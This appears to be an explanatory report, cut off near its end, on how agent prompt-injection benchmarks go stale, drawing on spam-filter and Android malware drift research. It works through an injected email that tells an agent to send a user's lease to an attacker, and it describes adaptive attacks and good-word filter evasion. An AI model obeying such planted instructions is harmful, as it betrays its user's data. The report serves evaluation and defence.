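# What spam and malware arms races predict about the decay of agent security benchmarks

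## What agent security benchmarks measure and how they go out of date

An agent security benchmark is a set of test cases that measure how easily an outsider can take over an AI agent by planting text in the material it reads. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes this as a loop in which software prompts the model, acts on the output (for example, by running the tool call the model picked) and puts the result into the next prompt. So whatever the agent looks up ends up in the same text as its instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the most widely used of these benchmarks, points out that a language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

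In an indirect prompt injection, a third party exploits this weakness by writing instructions into a web page, file or email, hoping that the agent will read them and act against its user. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking in its technical post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

Most agent security benchmarks replay a fixed set of attacks written at a particular time. Developers then keep training their models and attackers keep looking for new tricks, but the benchmark stays the same. Spam filtering and antivirus research had this problem much earlier, and their long record of measurements may help estimate how quickly a fixed set of attacks stops being informative.

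### A test case, taken apart

Suppose Maria is moving house. Her agent can read her email, calendar and files. She asks it to compare quotes emailed by three removal firms and enter the cheapest firm's date in her calendar. One of the emails is from an attacker posing as a removal firm. Below the price, the attacker has added a paragraph telling the agent to send Maria's signed lease to an outside address.

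To turn this into a test case, a benchmark's designers specify four things. The user task is to compare quotes. The injected goal is to steal the lease. The injection point is the body of that one email. The scoring rule is a small program that searches the outbox after the run and records a hijack if the lease went to the attacker's address. Usually a second check measures utility, which here means whether the right date reached the calendar. Without it, an agent that refused to open any email would get a perfect score.

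Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, specified the 41 scenarios of a public hacking competition in these same four parts. For scoring, Debenedetti and colleagues had preferred a plain program to a language model, because the injected text may also manipulate a model that reads it. But a program can only check for actions that leave a trace, and Dziemian and colleagues also wanted to know whether the agent's final answer hid the hijack from its user. They used both kinds of judge in 32 scenarios, a program alone in 7 and a model alone in 2.

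Agent security benchmarks get large by combining user tasks with injected goals. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 user tasks and 28 injected goals across three settings, and it pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which makes 560 cases (20 × 9, 20 × 9 and 20 × 10). By default, all of them use one generic style of attack. This is normal practice and there are good reasons for it, but it means that hundreds of cases can stop being useful at once if a developer trains a model to disregard that style.

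### Attack success rate

The headline figure is nearly always the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. It means little until one knows what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. That is an ASR of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission, from the same events. (The paper reports the rate per attempt.)

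ASR also rises with the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works once in a hundred times therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from a published comparison that scored one attack method on a single response per prompt and another on the best of 392. CAISI tried five injected goals once each and got an average ASR of 57%; with 25 tries each, the average rose to 80%. If every goal had a 57% chance of success on a single try, 25 tries would have raised the average to almost 100%. It reached only 80% because some goals succeeded far more readily than others, a difference the average concealed.

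Chouldechova and colleagues wrote about jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its own restrictions, but their argument also applies to agents. An ASR estimates a quantity that is defined only relative to a threat model: what the attackers are after, what resources they have, and what counts as success. Two ASRs are comparable if they estimate the same quantity and the measurement is sound for both. Errors by the judge can make the measurement unsound. In one of their worked examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But its errors skew in different directions for the two systems, so their measured ASRs are 60% and 46%. When ASR drops from one model generation to the next, some of the drop may therefore come from how the judge handles the newer model's answers.

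### Static sets, adaptive attackers, drift and evasion

A static test set is a collection of attacks that is fixed before the system under test is chosen and not changed in response to that system. In such a test, Maria's bogus removal firm would send the same paragraph to every agent. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that watches how the target responds and changes the attack accordingly. If Maria's agent ignores the paragraph, the attacker rewrites it and tries again.

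Static sets take few resources to run, and anyone can repeat the test and compare results. They also measure less than people tend to assume. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for making agents more robust, explicitly limits its claims to attacks chosen independently of the defended model. The paper also describes a trial with an automated adaptive attacker. The attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero in most configurations, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper warns that such a failed run is not evidence of robustness. An adaptive ASR is therefore best read as a lower bound, because a better attacker might succeed more often.

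Two further terms come from spam and malware research. Concept drift is change over time in the data a classifier receives, so that what it learned no longer fits. Some researchers use the term more strictly. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), on malware classification, reserves it for cases where the same visible features come to mean something different, such as when a new family of malware looks just like harmless apps. The paper uses other names for changes in how often certain features occur or in how common malware is overall. The broad sense is enough for most purposes. Evasion, which is narrower than drift in either sense, is the deliberate alteration of a message, program or instruction so that a particular defence misses it.

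According to *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), people's idea of an unwanted message may stay the same for years while the statistics of spam drift, partly because spammers respond to filters and partly because the products and scams they push go in and out of fashion. Only evasion depends on which filter is in use. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) makes this dependence central to its account, in which the choice of classifier partly determines which way the data will drift. A rate of decay measured on one filter therefore depends partly on that filter and on how much money could be made by beating it.

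### What exactly gets old

People say that a benchmark is out of date and mean at least three different things by it.

One reason a benchmark's attacks stop working is that defenders have learned them. This can happen through deliberate training, and the people who collect attacks often help. Dziemian and colleagues give each laboratory the attacks made against its own models, for robustness research. This is plainly good for users, but it presumably shortens the time those attacks are useful as test items. Training on attacks doesn't always make agents safer, however. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and a large collection of attacks may turn out to be one attack repeated. Some attacks in a set could therefore still work even after many developers have trained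 on it.

A benchmark's tasks and environments go out of date separately from its attacks. Li and colleagues found that user tasks in two older benchmarks take one step on average, compared with 7.1 in their own. They also found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes along. A defence can therefore force the agent to stick to its initial plan, which blocks most injections and barely reduces performance on tasks where that plan was right. Similarly, if the test environment hardly ever contains a legitimate instruction, a filter can discard all instructions with little loss of utility. Real checkout pages, however, do contain legitimate instructions, such as to log in first. When Li and colleagues put helpful instructions of this kind into their tasks, some filters reduced the agent's utility to near zero. Newer benchmarks have moved towards longer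 tasks; *INFUSE* (2026), for example, pairs 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios.

A test set also needs to match what attackers currently do. Maria's test case has its injection in an email. If attackers move on to calendar invitations, the email cases may still be realistic and succeed as often as before against current agents, but the set won't measure how those agents handle malicious invitations. The attackers' goals in a test set can also stop matching current threats. CAISI found that AgentDojo did not cover some of the risks it cared about most, and added cases in which the agent runs a stranger's program, leaks a whole store of files or sends phishing emails to the user's contacts. Zou (2025) wrote in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that none of the static benchmarks contained the successful attacks from a large public competition. He works for the company that runs the competitions,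 so he has an interest in the claim, but it is unsurprising because people invented those attacks after the benchmarks came out.

### Frozen detectors and frozen attacks

A decay rate from the spam or malware literature does not transfer directly to agent benchmarks, because studies in the two literatures hold different variables constant.

The notation *a*(*i*, *j*) means the share of attacks from year *i* that succeed against a system from year *j*. A typical malware study tests a frozen detector, which is trained once and then tested on later material without being updated. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018. It required the training samples to predate the test samples, because no real product could train on samples from the future. Such a study measures *a*(0, 0), *a*(1, 0), *a*(2, 0) and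 so on. Because the attacks change and the detector doesn't, more attacks succeed each year and the detector's score falls.

Agent benchmarks do the reverse. They keep the attacks from year 0 and test each year's new models against them, which gives *a*(0, 0), *a*(0, 1), *a*(0, 2). Since only the defenders change, fewer attacks succeed and the systems look safer.

Maria uses this year's agent and faces this year's attackers, so her risk is closer to *a*(*t*, *t*) than to either series, and higher still if an attacker adapts to her agent in particular. The frozen detector overstates the risk for anyone who updates their filter, while the frozen attack set understates it for anyone facing live attackers. The first series measures how fast attackers move beyond what a defender knew, and the second measures how fast defenders learn from past attacks. These speeds may differ, so anyone who uses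 one field to predict the other has to justify doing so.

### Reading a falling score

The agent security literature has no settled names for two quantities this section needs, so this report uses its own working terms. The first, potency, is the share of attacks in a fixed set that still succeed against a given system. If testers run each attack once, potency equals the ASR on that set. If they run each attack on twenty tasks, they should state the rule they use to decide whether an attack still works.

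The validity ratio is the ASR measured with a static test set divided by the ASR an adaptive attacker reaches on the same system and tasks. A ratio near 1 means the static set gives about the right answer, while a ratio near 0 means it misses nearly everything a determined attacker would find. When CAISI's testers wrote attacks specifically for one model, ASR rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81%, a ratio of 0.14. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a purpose-built injection filter called PIGuard stopped every static attack on one model but let through 28% of the adaptive ones, a ratio of 0.

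Suppose a benchmark's static ASR falls from 40% in 2024 to 10% in 2026 as new agents come out, and that adaptive attackers reached 50% in 2024. How to interpret the fall depends on the adaptive ASR in 2026, which the benchmark does not provide.

| What happened | Static ASR, 2024 → 2026 | Adaptive ASR, 2024 → 2026 | Validity ratio, 2024 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents became safer | 40% → 10% | 50% → 12.5% | 0.8 → 0.8 |
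| The set went stale | 40% → 10% | 50% → 50% | 0.8 → 0.2 |
| Both | 40% → 10% | 50% → 25% | 0.8 → 0.4 |

The static column is identical in all three rows. A reader who sees only that column can tell that the newer agents resist these particular attacks better, but not whether Maria's lease is any safer.

The ratio is hard to measure. Both ASRs must come from the same cases, and in published figures they often don't. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports defences with low static ASR and up to 50% adaptive ASR, but the static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive one a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so their ratio would probably exaggerate the gap. The ratio can also exceed 1 if adapting an attack weakens it. *AgentCanary* (2026) refined attack prompts in response to the agent's feedback, and the refined prompts sometimes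 made models more cautious. A sensible attacker would then go back to the old attack, so the denominator should be the highest ASR from any attack, old or new.

Scores of zero are the hardest to interpret. The security company PromptArmor advertises its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model from October 2026. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is true, every other known benchmark gives the model a score of zero. That score could mean that the model is very hard to hijack or that its developers have seen the test. If the adaptive attacker also fails, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

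### Half-life

To compare rates of decay across fields one needs a common unit. The half-life is the time in which a stated quantity falls to half its starting value. The quantity may be a detector's score, potency or the validity ratio, and one has to say which. If *S*(0) is the starting value and *h* the half-life, the value after time *t* is

S(t) = S(0) × 2^(−t/h)

and two measurements are enough to solve for *h*:

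h = t / log₂(S(0) / S(t))

In the invented benchmark, potency (with each attack run once) fell from 40% to 10% in 24 months. It halved twice in that time, so its half-life is 12 months.

The formula also splits the fall into its causes. Static ASR equals the validity ratio times the adaptive ASR. If both of these decay exponentially, their exponents add, and

1/h(static) = 1/h(validity) + 1/h(adaptive)

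In the last row of the table, the validity ratio and the adaptive ASR each halved in 24 months, so potency has a half-life of 12 months (1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12). In the middle row, the adaptive ASR did not change, and the 12-month half-life comes entirely from the test set going stale. In the first row, potency has a short half-life even though the test set has lost none of its validity. People who confuse the half-life of potency with that of validity will discard good tests or keep bad ones.

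All of this assumes exponential decay, meaning that the quantity falls by the same proportion in every equal period of time. Testing that assumption takes at least three data points, because some exponential curve passes through any two positive values. If the decay was exponential, the invented benchmark should have stood at 20% after 12 months. If it instead stood at 38% and then dropped to 10% in the week a new model came out, the 12-month half-life does not describe how it declined.

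There are several reasons to expect a smooth curve to fit poorly. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) cites a standard division of drift into sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring, and sudden and recurring drift don't look much like a smooth curve. Scores may also level off. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of clean runs as hijacks, the measured attack success rate will settle near 2% however good the agents become. Low rates are also noisy, since a fall from 4 successes in 200 cases to 2 halves the rate but could easily be luck. Finally, calendar time may be the wrong scale for agents, because a model's resistance to a fixed set of attacks changes mainly when its developer ships an update, and updates come at uneven intervals.

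## Spam filters and the mail collections used to test them

Some people kept the spam they received over many years. Researchers can use these archives to check how long particular spam tricks lasted, and whether a filter's results on their test collections reflected how well it would do on real mail.

### How a filter scores a message

Many filters of the early 2000s worked by counting words. The usual design, naive Bayes, starts from a pile of messages that users have labelled as spam or legitimate, and works out how often each word occurs in each kind. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score of a new message as a sum:

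score = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The first term reflects how much of all mail is spam, and each word in the message adds another term. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another, which they aren't.

Suppose half of Maria's mail is spam, so that the first term is zero, and her filter knows only three words. (For simplicity, this example ignores words that are missing from a message.)

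| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight (log₂ of the ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 8% | 1% | +3 |
| free | 20% | 5% | +2 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −3 |

A message containing "free" and "mortgage" scores 5, which means odds of 32 to 1 that it is spam. Maria would rather see some spam than lose a letter from her landlord, so her filter blocks only messages that score above 3, or odds of 8 to 1. It blocks this one, but if the spammer adds the word "meeting", the score drops to 2 and the message reaches her inbox.

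A spammer can either hide the words that count against a message or add words that count in its favour. Spammers began by hiding words, and Tom Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes how they broke up telltale words with punctuation or web-page code that the reader never saw. Some filters then removed this clutter before scoring the message and counted it as further evidence of spam. According to *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, retraining the filters made spammers switch disguises, and eventually they put their text into images. Filter makers responded with text recognition and signatures of known spam images, so spammers made small random changes to each image.

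Adding innocent words to spam became known as the good word attack, and people disagreed about whether it would work. Paul Graham, whose essays had made Bayesian filtering popular, thought it mostly wouldn't, because the words that count most in a message's favour are personal ones, such as the names of friends or terms from work, which a spammer has no way of knowing. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* contrasts this view with an experiment in which common English words seriously weakened one filter, SpamBayes, though another, CRM114, held up well.

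Words added to spam can also make a filter block more legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which common words reduced a filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. A test that counts only missed spam would not detect this harm from retraining on padded spam.

### What shuffled collections hid

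Researchers usually tested filters by collecting spam and legitimate mail, training the filter on most of it and testing on the rest. In the early 2000s, Fawcett, of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, objected that this treated a changing problem as a static one. He used "in vivo" to describe a filter running on one person's real account as mail arrives over time.

One of his objections concerned the share of spam, which ranged from 16.6% to 88.2% across research collections. Even within one user's mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% over a month.

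Which of two filters is better can depend on how much of the mail is spam. Suppose filter A misses 10% of spam and blocks 0.5% of legitimate mail, while filter B misses 4% of spam and blocks 2% of legitimate mail. Following Fawcett, count a lost legitimate message as ten times as bad as a spam received, so that each spam received adds one point of harm and each legitimate message lost adds ten. On a day when 32% of mail is spam, A causes 6.6 points of harm per 100 messages and B causes 14.9. On a day when 90% is spam, A causes 9.5 and B causes 5.6. A comparison on a fixed collection with one share of spam therefore holds only for accounts with a similar share.

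The content of spam also changed, but unevenly. Fawcett took an archive of spam from 2002 and marked every week in which a word was significantly more common than its average for the year. Words from a Nigerian money scam peaked in week 18, while "christmas" peaked late in the year and presumably did so again the next. In April 2003 spammers advertised packs of playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign was huge but brief, and few of its distinctive words helped filters much afterwards. Spam about mortgages and pornography continued throughout. Fawcett concluded that spam was a mixture of constant, seasonal and one-off material, which is different from one topic gradually replacing another.

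Splitting a collection randomly into training and test sets hides all of this. If a campaign sends 100 nearly identical messages in a week, an 80/20 split puts about 80 of them in the training set. The filter then easily recognises the other 20, which raises its score. On a real account, the first of those messages arrives before the filter has seen any of them. Researchers often couldn't fix this by sorting the messages by date because, as Fawcett points out, the standard collections had no reliable timestamps.

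Legitimate mail was also hard to obtain, since few people want to publish theirs. Some researchers used posts from a moderated mailing list for linguists instead. Others reduced each message to a table of word frequencies, which protected the senders but made the collection useless for testing filters that relied on anything else. Such a collection goes out of date as soon as filters start examining hidden code or images, even if spammers haven't changed anything.

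Fawcett could show that spam drifted, but he thought the amount of drift was hard to estimate, partly because researchers had no agreed way to measure it.

### Which tricks died out

Calton Pu and Steve Webb's *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006) tracked, month by month, the share of archived spam messages that triggered each of 495 rules in SpamAssassin, an open-source filter. Each rule detects one feature of a message, such as a forged header. The archive covered about three years, starting in January 2003, with an average of 38,889 messages a month (roughly 1.4 million in all).

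Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages from July 2003 to August 2007 and compared the results:

| What happened to the technique | Pu and Webb, 495 rules | Irwin and Friedman, 634 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fell to zero or near zero | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted to the end | 13% | 31% |
| Fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern | 39% | 18% |

About half the techniques had disappeared by the end of each study. The figures don't quite support the conclusion that half of a fixed set of spam tricks becomes obsolete in three or four years.

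Pu and Webb didn't publish the procedure they used to sort the curves, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. They count a technique as extinct if it is missing from the final month, unless its curve fluctuated a lot. Their sample averaged only 3,385 messages a month, so a technique that appears in one message in 5,000 would be missing from about half of all months of that size by chance. A technique that was hardly ever used would also count as extinct. And since the rules can only detect techniques that SpamAssassin's developers already knew about, the method is much better at detecting when techniques disappear than when new ones appear.

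The percentages also don't show how long each technique took to disappear, which could be anywhere from a month to the whole period, so calculating a half-life would require the monthly curves. The percentages do support the looser conclusion that a minority of techniques lasted for years while many others came and went. Wang, Irani and Pu later examined 5.1 million spam emails from 1998 to 2013 in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* and also described continual change.

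Irwin and Friedman also report a second measure of turnover, though only as a difficulty for their comparison. Version 3.1 of SpamAssassin had 795 rules and version 3.2 had 746, but only 383 rules were in both. The developers had replaced more than half of their rules between the two releases. Some of those changes may have been tidying up rather than responses to spammers. Still, much of a test set that exercised the old rules one by one would have tested rules that were no longer in the product.

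### A stream in place of a pile

From 2005 to 2007, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by NIST, ran a Spam Track that dealt with several of Fawcett's complaints. The test program gave a filter one message at a time, in order of arrival. The filter returned a verdict and a score. The program then gave it the correct label, which it could learn from before the next message.

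This procedure removed the unfair advantage of shuffling. When a new campaign started, the filter had seen no examples of it, so its result depended on how quickly it learned. Every filter received the same messages in the same order, so others could repeat the test. The track came much closer to measuring *a*(*t*, *t*), today's attacks against today's system, than a test with a frozen filter or a frozen set of attacks can.

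Immediate and complete feedback favored the filters, because real users don't label every message as it arrives. Later tasks therefore varied how much feedback a filter received and how often. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) lists the public 2007 collection as 50,199 spam and 25,220 legitimate messages. TREC built the collection to be used in time order, but the paper's test uses an ordinary 80/20 split without regard to that order.

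However, the senders in a recorded stream can't react to a new filter. If the filter learns to block every message that mentions mortgages, the next mortgage advertisement in the recording is unchanged, whereas on a live account its sender might have noticed the falling response and changed the text. The recorded senders faced the filters of their own day and had no reason to look for weaknesses in one that didn't exist yet.

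A filter can therefore do well on a stream and still have a weakness that nobody was exploiting at the time. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) notes that many filters performed well in the 2005 track, then demonstrates an attack on POPFile. Most similar filters, including SpamBayes, register only whether a word occurs in a message, but POPFile counted every repetition. If Maria's filter worked like POPFile, five copies of "meeting" would take 15 off the score instead of 3, and repeating one well-chosen word would outweigh almost anything else in the message. The attack doesn't work against SpamBayes, so it would appear in recorded mail only if enough spammers were trying to reach POPFile users.

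A good overall score can also hide a whole category of failures. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* describes a test of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages, in which filters caught about 98% of the spam but missed nearly all of the backscatter, the bounce messages sent to people whose addresses a spammer has forged. Backscatter made up only 1% of the spam in that test, so missing it hardly affected the overall score. If it had grown to 20% of spam, the same filters would have scored far worse.

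### Drift compared with deliberate evasion

Good word attacks are a form of evasion rather than drift. Lowd and Meek measured how much an attacker gains by choosing the words to suit the filter.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The test messages came from different users and from the first eight days of May. Both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that was partly the result of users' labelling mistakes. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

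A passive attacker has no access to the filter and has to guess which words will help. An active attacker sends test messages and observes which ones get through. This attacker changes one word at a time to find a message that the filter only just blocks, and can then use that message to test every word in a dictionary.

| How the attacker chooses words | Test messages sent (naive Bayes / maximum entropy) | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
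|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | none | counterproductive | counterproductive |
| Common words, best list | none | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam, best list | none | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 3,083 / 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found by testing | 61,982 / 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words made messages look more like spam, apparently because spammers had already overused them. The 112 words that got spam past naive Bayes came from comparing current spam with Reuters news articles from 1987. Ordinary English from seventeen years earlier could still get spam past a filter trained in 2004, which suggests that the language of legitimate mail changes slowly even when spam changes quickly.

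The ranking of the two filters also reversed under active attack. In the static test, maximum entropy let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes. It did so partly by giving some words very large weights in a message's favour, and an active attacker could find those words. The attacker then needed only 9 words to defeat maximum entropy, compared with 29 for naive Bayes.

Whether an attacker would go to this trouble depends on the reward. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million spam emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The same weakness could therefore go unexploited for years in a small product but need urgent fixing in a popular one.

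### What retraining does and doesn't fix

Lowd and Meek also tested retraining as a defence. They added good words to the spam in half of their test messages, retrained the filters on that half and measured the result on the other half. Before retraining, the attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack, and sometimes slightly more.

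The experiment tested the retrained filters only against word lists that came from testing the old filters. Recovery looks complete because one round of retraining reduced the potency of those lists to almost nothing. But the attacker had no chance to respond, so the experiment didn't measure how many words a new active attack on the retrained filter would need. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining can happen faster than spammers find new lists. They also call the experiment preliminary, and say that the result will depend on how often attacks come and how quickly labelled messages arrive.

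Once "meeting" appears in 8% of spam as well as 8% of legitimate mail, Maria's retrained filter gives the word a weight of zero, and the disguised message scores 5 again. If spammers keep using the word, it starts to count against them. But retraining only removes the advantage of words that spammers have already used, and most people's legitimate mail contains many others.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues tried to work out whether a filter could be prepared for the attack in advance. The paper treats filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter's designer each weigh gains against losses. Every change to a message hurts the spammer somehow, for instance by weakening the sales pitch. The spammer looks for the least damaging set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them if delivery is worth more than the harm they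 do. The designer can do the same calculation, so for each incoming message the filter adds up the probabilities of all the original messages that a spammer would have turned into it.

In Maria's case, 1.6% of spam contains both "free" and "mortgage" (20% × 8%). If every spammer with such a message adds "meeting", then 1.6% of spam contains all three words, compared with only 0.004% of legitimate mail (5% × 1% × 8%). The odds that the disguised message is spam are therefore 400 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 with the ordinary filter, and the added word "meeting" is now the strongest evidence that it is spam.

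This approach depends on predicting the spammer's choice correctly. If the spammer chooses a different word with the same weight, the calculation doesn't help. Lowd and Meek object that the model assumes a spammer who knows everything about the original filter and plays perfectly against it, but doesn't know that the filter has since been adjusted. Real spammers know less and keep trying. This seems a fair criticism of the 2004 model as a practical defence, but it is less of a problem for the underlying idea that a filter's error rate depends on what its opponent can feasibly do. No collection of old mail contains that information.

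### Recent measurements on later messages

Three recent papers measure how trained filters perform on messages unlike those they learned from. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, studied phishing, which tries to trick people into giving away personal information. They classified phishers' web addresses rather than the text of their emails. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpamDam*, studied spam sent as text messages (SMS). Hotoğlu and colleagues attacked six email filters based on neural networks.

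| Study | Training data | Test data | Result on similar data → result on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Komninos, phishing addresses | 2016 | 2019, 2021, 2024 | 86.3% detected → 56.2%, 65.9%, 56.9% |
| Li and colleagues, SMS, older model | 2012 | first quarters of 2018 to 2023 | 99.0% detected → between 60.3% and 82.6% |
| Li and colleagues, SMS, newer model | up to the end of 2018 | first quarters of 2019 to 2023 | 99.0% detected → between 98.3% and 99.1% |
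| Hotoğlu and colleagues, email | 80% of the Enron collection | the other 20%, altered by an attacker | 97–99% accuracy → as low as 54% |
| Hotoğlu and colleagues, email | 80% of the Enron collection | 1,000 messages written by an AI model | 97–99% accuracy → 32% to 71% |

In the phishing test, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost about 30 percentage points of detection in three years. It then did better on addresses from 2021 than on those from 2019, but by 2024 it had fallen back to its 2019 level. Steady decay would not produce this pattern, and each year's addresses came from a different dataset, so part of the loss probably reflects who collected the addresses and how, rather than drift.

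Some years were also harder than others. When Fernando and Komninos trained and tested the forest within 2021, it detected only 78.4%. Measured against that figure, the 2016 model had lost 12.5 points rather than 20. Newer training data didn't always help much. On addresses from 2024, a model trained in 2019 detected 68.1% and one trained in 2021 detected 68.9%.

In the same paper, Fernando and Komninos ran a cleaner test, in which the training and test data came from a single source, and the large losses mostly disappeared. They took three other public collections, each covering one to three years, and trained on the earlier part of each and tested on the later part. The random forest still detected between 93.9% and 96.5% of phishing addresses. However, these periods are shorter, and other types of classifier did worse in some cases.

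The SMS study has a similar difficulty. Its older model was trained on a well-known English collection with only 747 spam messages, while the later spam came from screenshots and posts on Twitter and Weibo, in dozens of languages. Detection dropped as soon as the source changed and then showed no downward trend (76.1% in early 2018 and 78.1% in early 2023). Adding messages from 2015 to the training set made the model worse on every later quarter in the table, whereas newer data should have helped if age were the main problem.

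The newer SMS model is the best evidence in these papers that spam may drift very little. Its training data included Twitter and Weibo messages up to the end of 2018, and more than four years later it still detected 98.3% of spam from the same sources. However, all the legitimate messages in the training data came from the two older collections, so a model could score well by learning to label anything from Twitter or Weibo as spam. When Li and colleagues tested a model built in the same way on a set that included ordinary tweets, it wrongly flagged 71% of the legitimate messages. The steady detection rate may therefore be partly due to the model labelling nearly everything as spam.

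Deliberate changes had a larger effect on that kind of model than the passage of time. Attackers in the SMS study made up to five invisible changes to the characters of each message and got 20% of 250 spam messages past a filter trained on recent data. Training the filter on examples of such attacks reduced this to 4.8%. The attack worked on English and Spanish messages but never on Chinese or Indonesian ones, so an average success rate would depend heavily on the languages in the test set.

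Hotoğlu and colleagues tested evasion without comparing an earlier period with a later one, so the accuracy losses they report are not rates of decay. They chose which words to alter by using one of the six filters to score how suspicious each word was. Replacing the most suspicious words with a meaningless token reduced that filter's accuracy from 98.6% to 55.4%, while a filter with a different architecture fell only from 98.9% to 88.8%. The same altered messages were therefore a much harder test for one filter than for another, although the attack did transfer to a third filter, whose accuracy fell almost as far as the first's. Swapping words for synonyms, which leaves the message readable, reduced the first filter's accuracy by only about two percentage points.

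The lowest figure, 54%, needs some caution because it comes from an attack that added legitimate-looking sentences to spam and spam-like sentences to legitimate mail. Spammers can do the first, but they can't normally alter mail that other people send.

For the last test, Hotoğlu and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. Five of the filters classified between 32% and 46% of them correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The sixth, which had been trained on a large body of general text before it was trained on spam, reached 71%. The new messages differed from the Enron mail in age, subject matter and authorship, so the test can't separate the effect of two decades of drift from the effect of machine authorship.

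## Android malware detectors tested on apps from later years

Fawcett couldn't run a long test of spam drift on the standard collections because their messages had no reliable dates. Android malware researchers, by contrast, have AndroZoo, a University of Luxembourg archive of more than 20 million apps, each with a date and many with antivirus scan results. They can therefore train a detector on one year's apps, freeze it and measure how much malware it misses in each month that follows.

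*TESSERACT* is the standard study of this kind. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues published the first version in 2019, and Kan and colleagues later extended it to 259,230 apps from January 2014 to December 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. They counted an app as malware if at least four engines flagged it and as benign if none did, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three engines.

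### How Drebin judges an app

The main detector in the study is Drebin, which Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014. It unpacks an app's file without running the app and lists the permissions the app requests (such as reading text messages), the Android functions its code calls, the web addresses it contains and the phone events that trigger it. Each possible item is a feature, with the value 1 if the app has it and 0 if it doesn't. The apps in the study had more than two million features in total, but Drebin did about as well with only the 10,000 that had the largest weights.

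Drebin then adds up weights, much as the early spam filters did for words:

score = b + Σ w(j) × x(j)

Here x(j) is the value of feature j, w(j) is its weight and b is a constant. The detector classifies an app as malware if its score is zero or more. The weights come from a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary that separates the malicious training apps from the benign ones by the widest margin.

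Suppose a torch app secretly copies its user's text messages. Reading messages has a weight of +0.8, launching itself when the phone starts has +0.5, a link to a popular video site has −0.4, and the constant is −0.7. The score is 0.2, so Drebin flags the app. If the next version no longer launches itself, the score drops to −0.3 and the app passes, although it still copies messages. The detector misses it whether its author made the change to escape detection or for some unrelated reason.

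### What random splits give away

Researchers usually sum up a detector's performance with the F1 score. It combines precision, here the share of flagged apps that really are malware, with recall, the share of malware that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious and a detector flags 60 apps, 50 of them correctly, its precision is 83%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 0.63.

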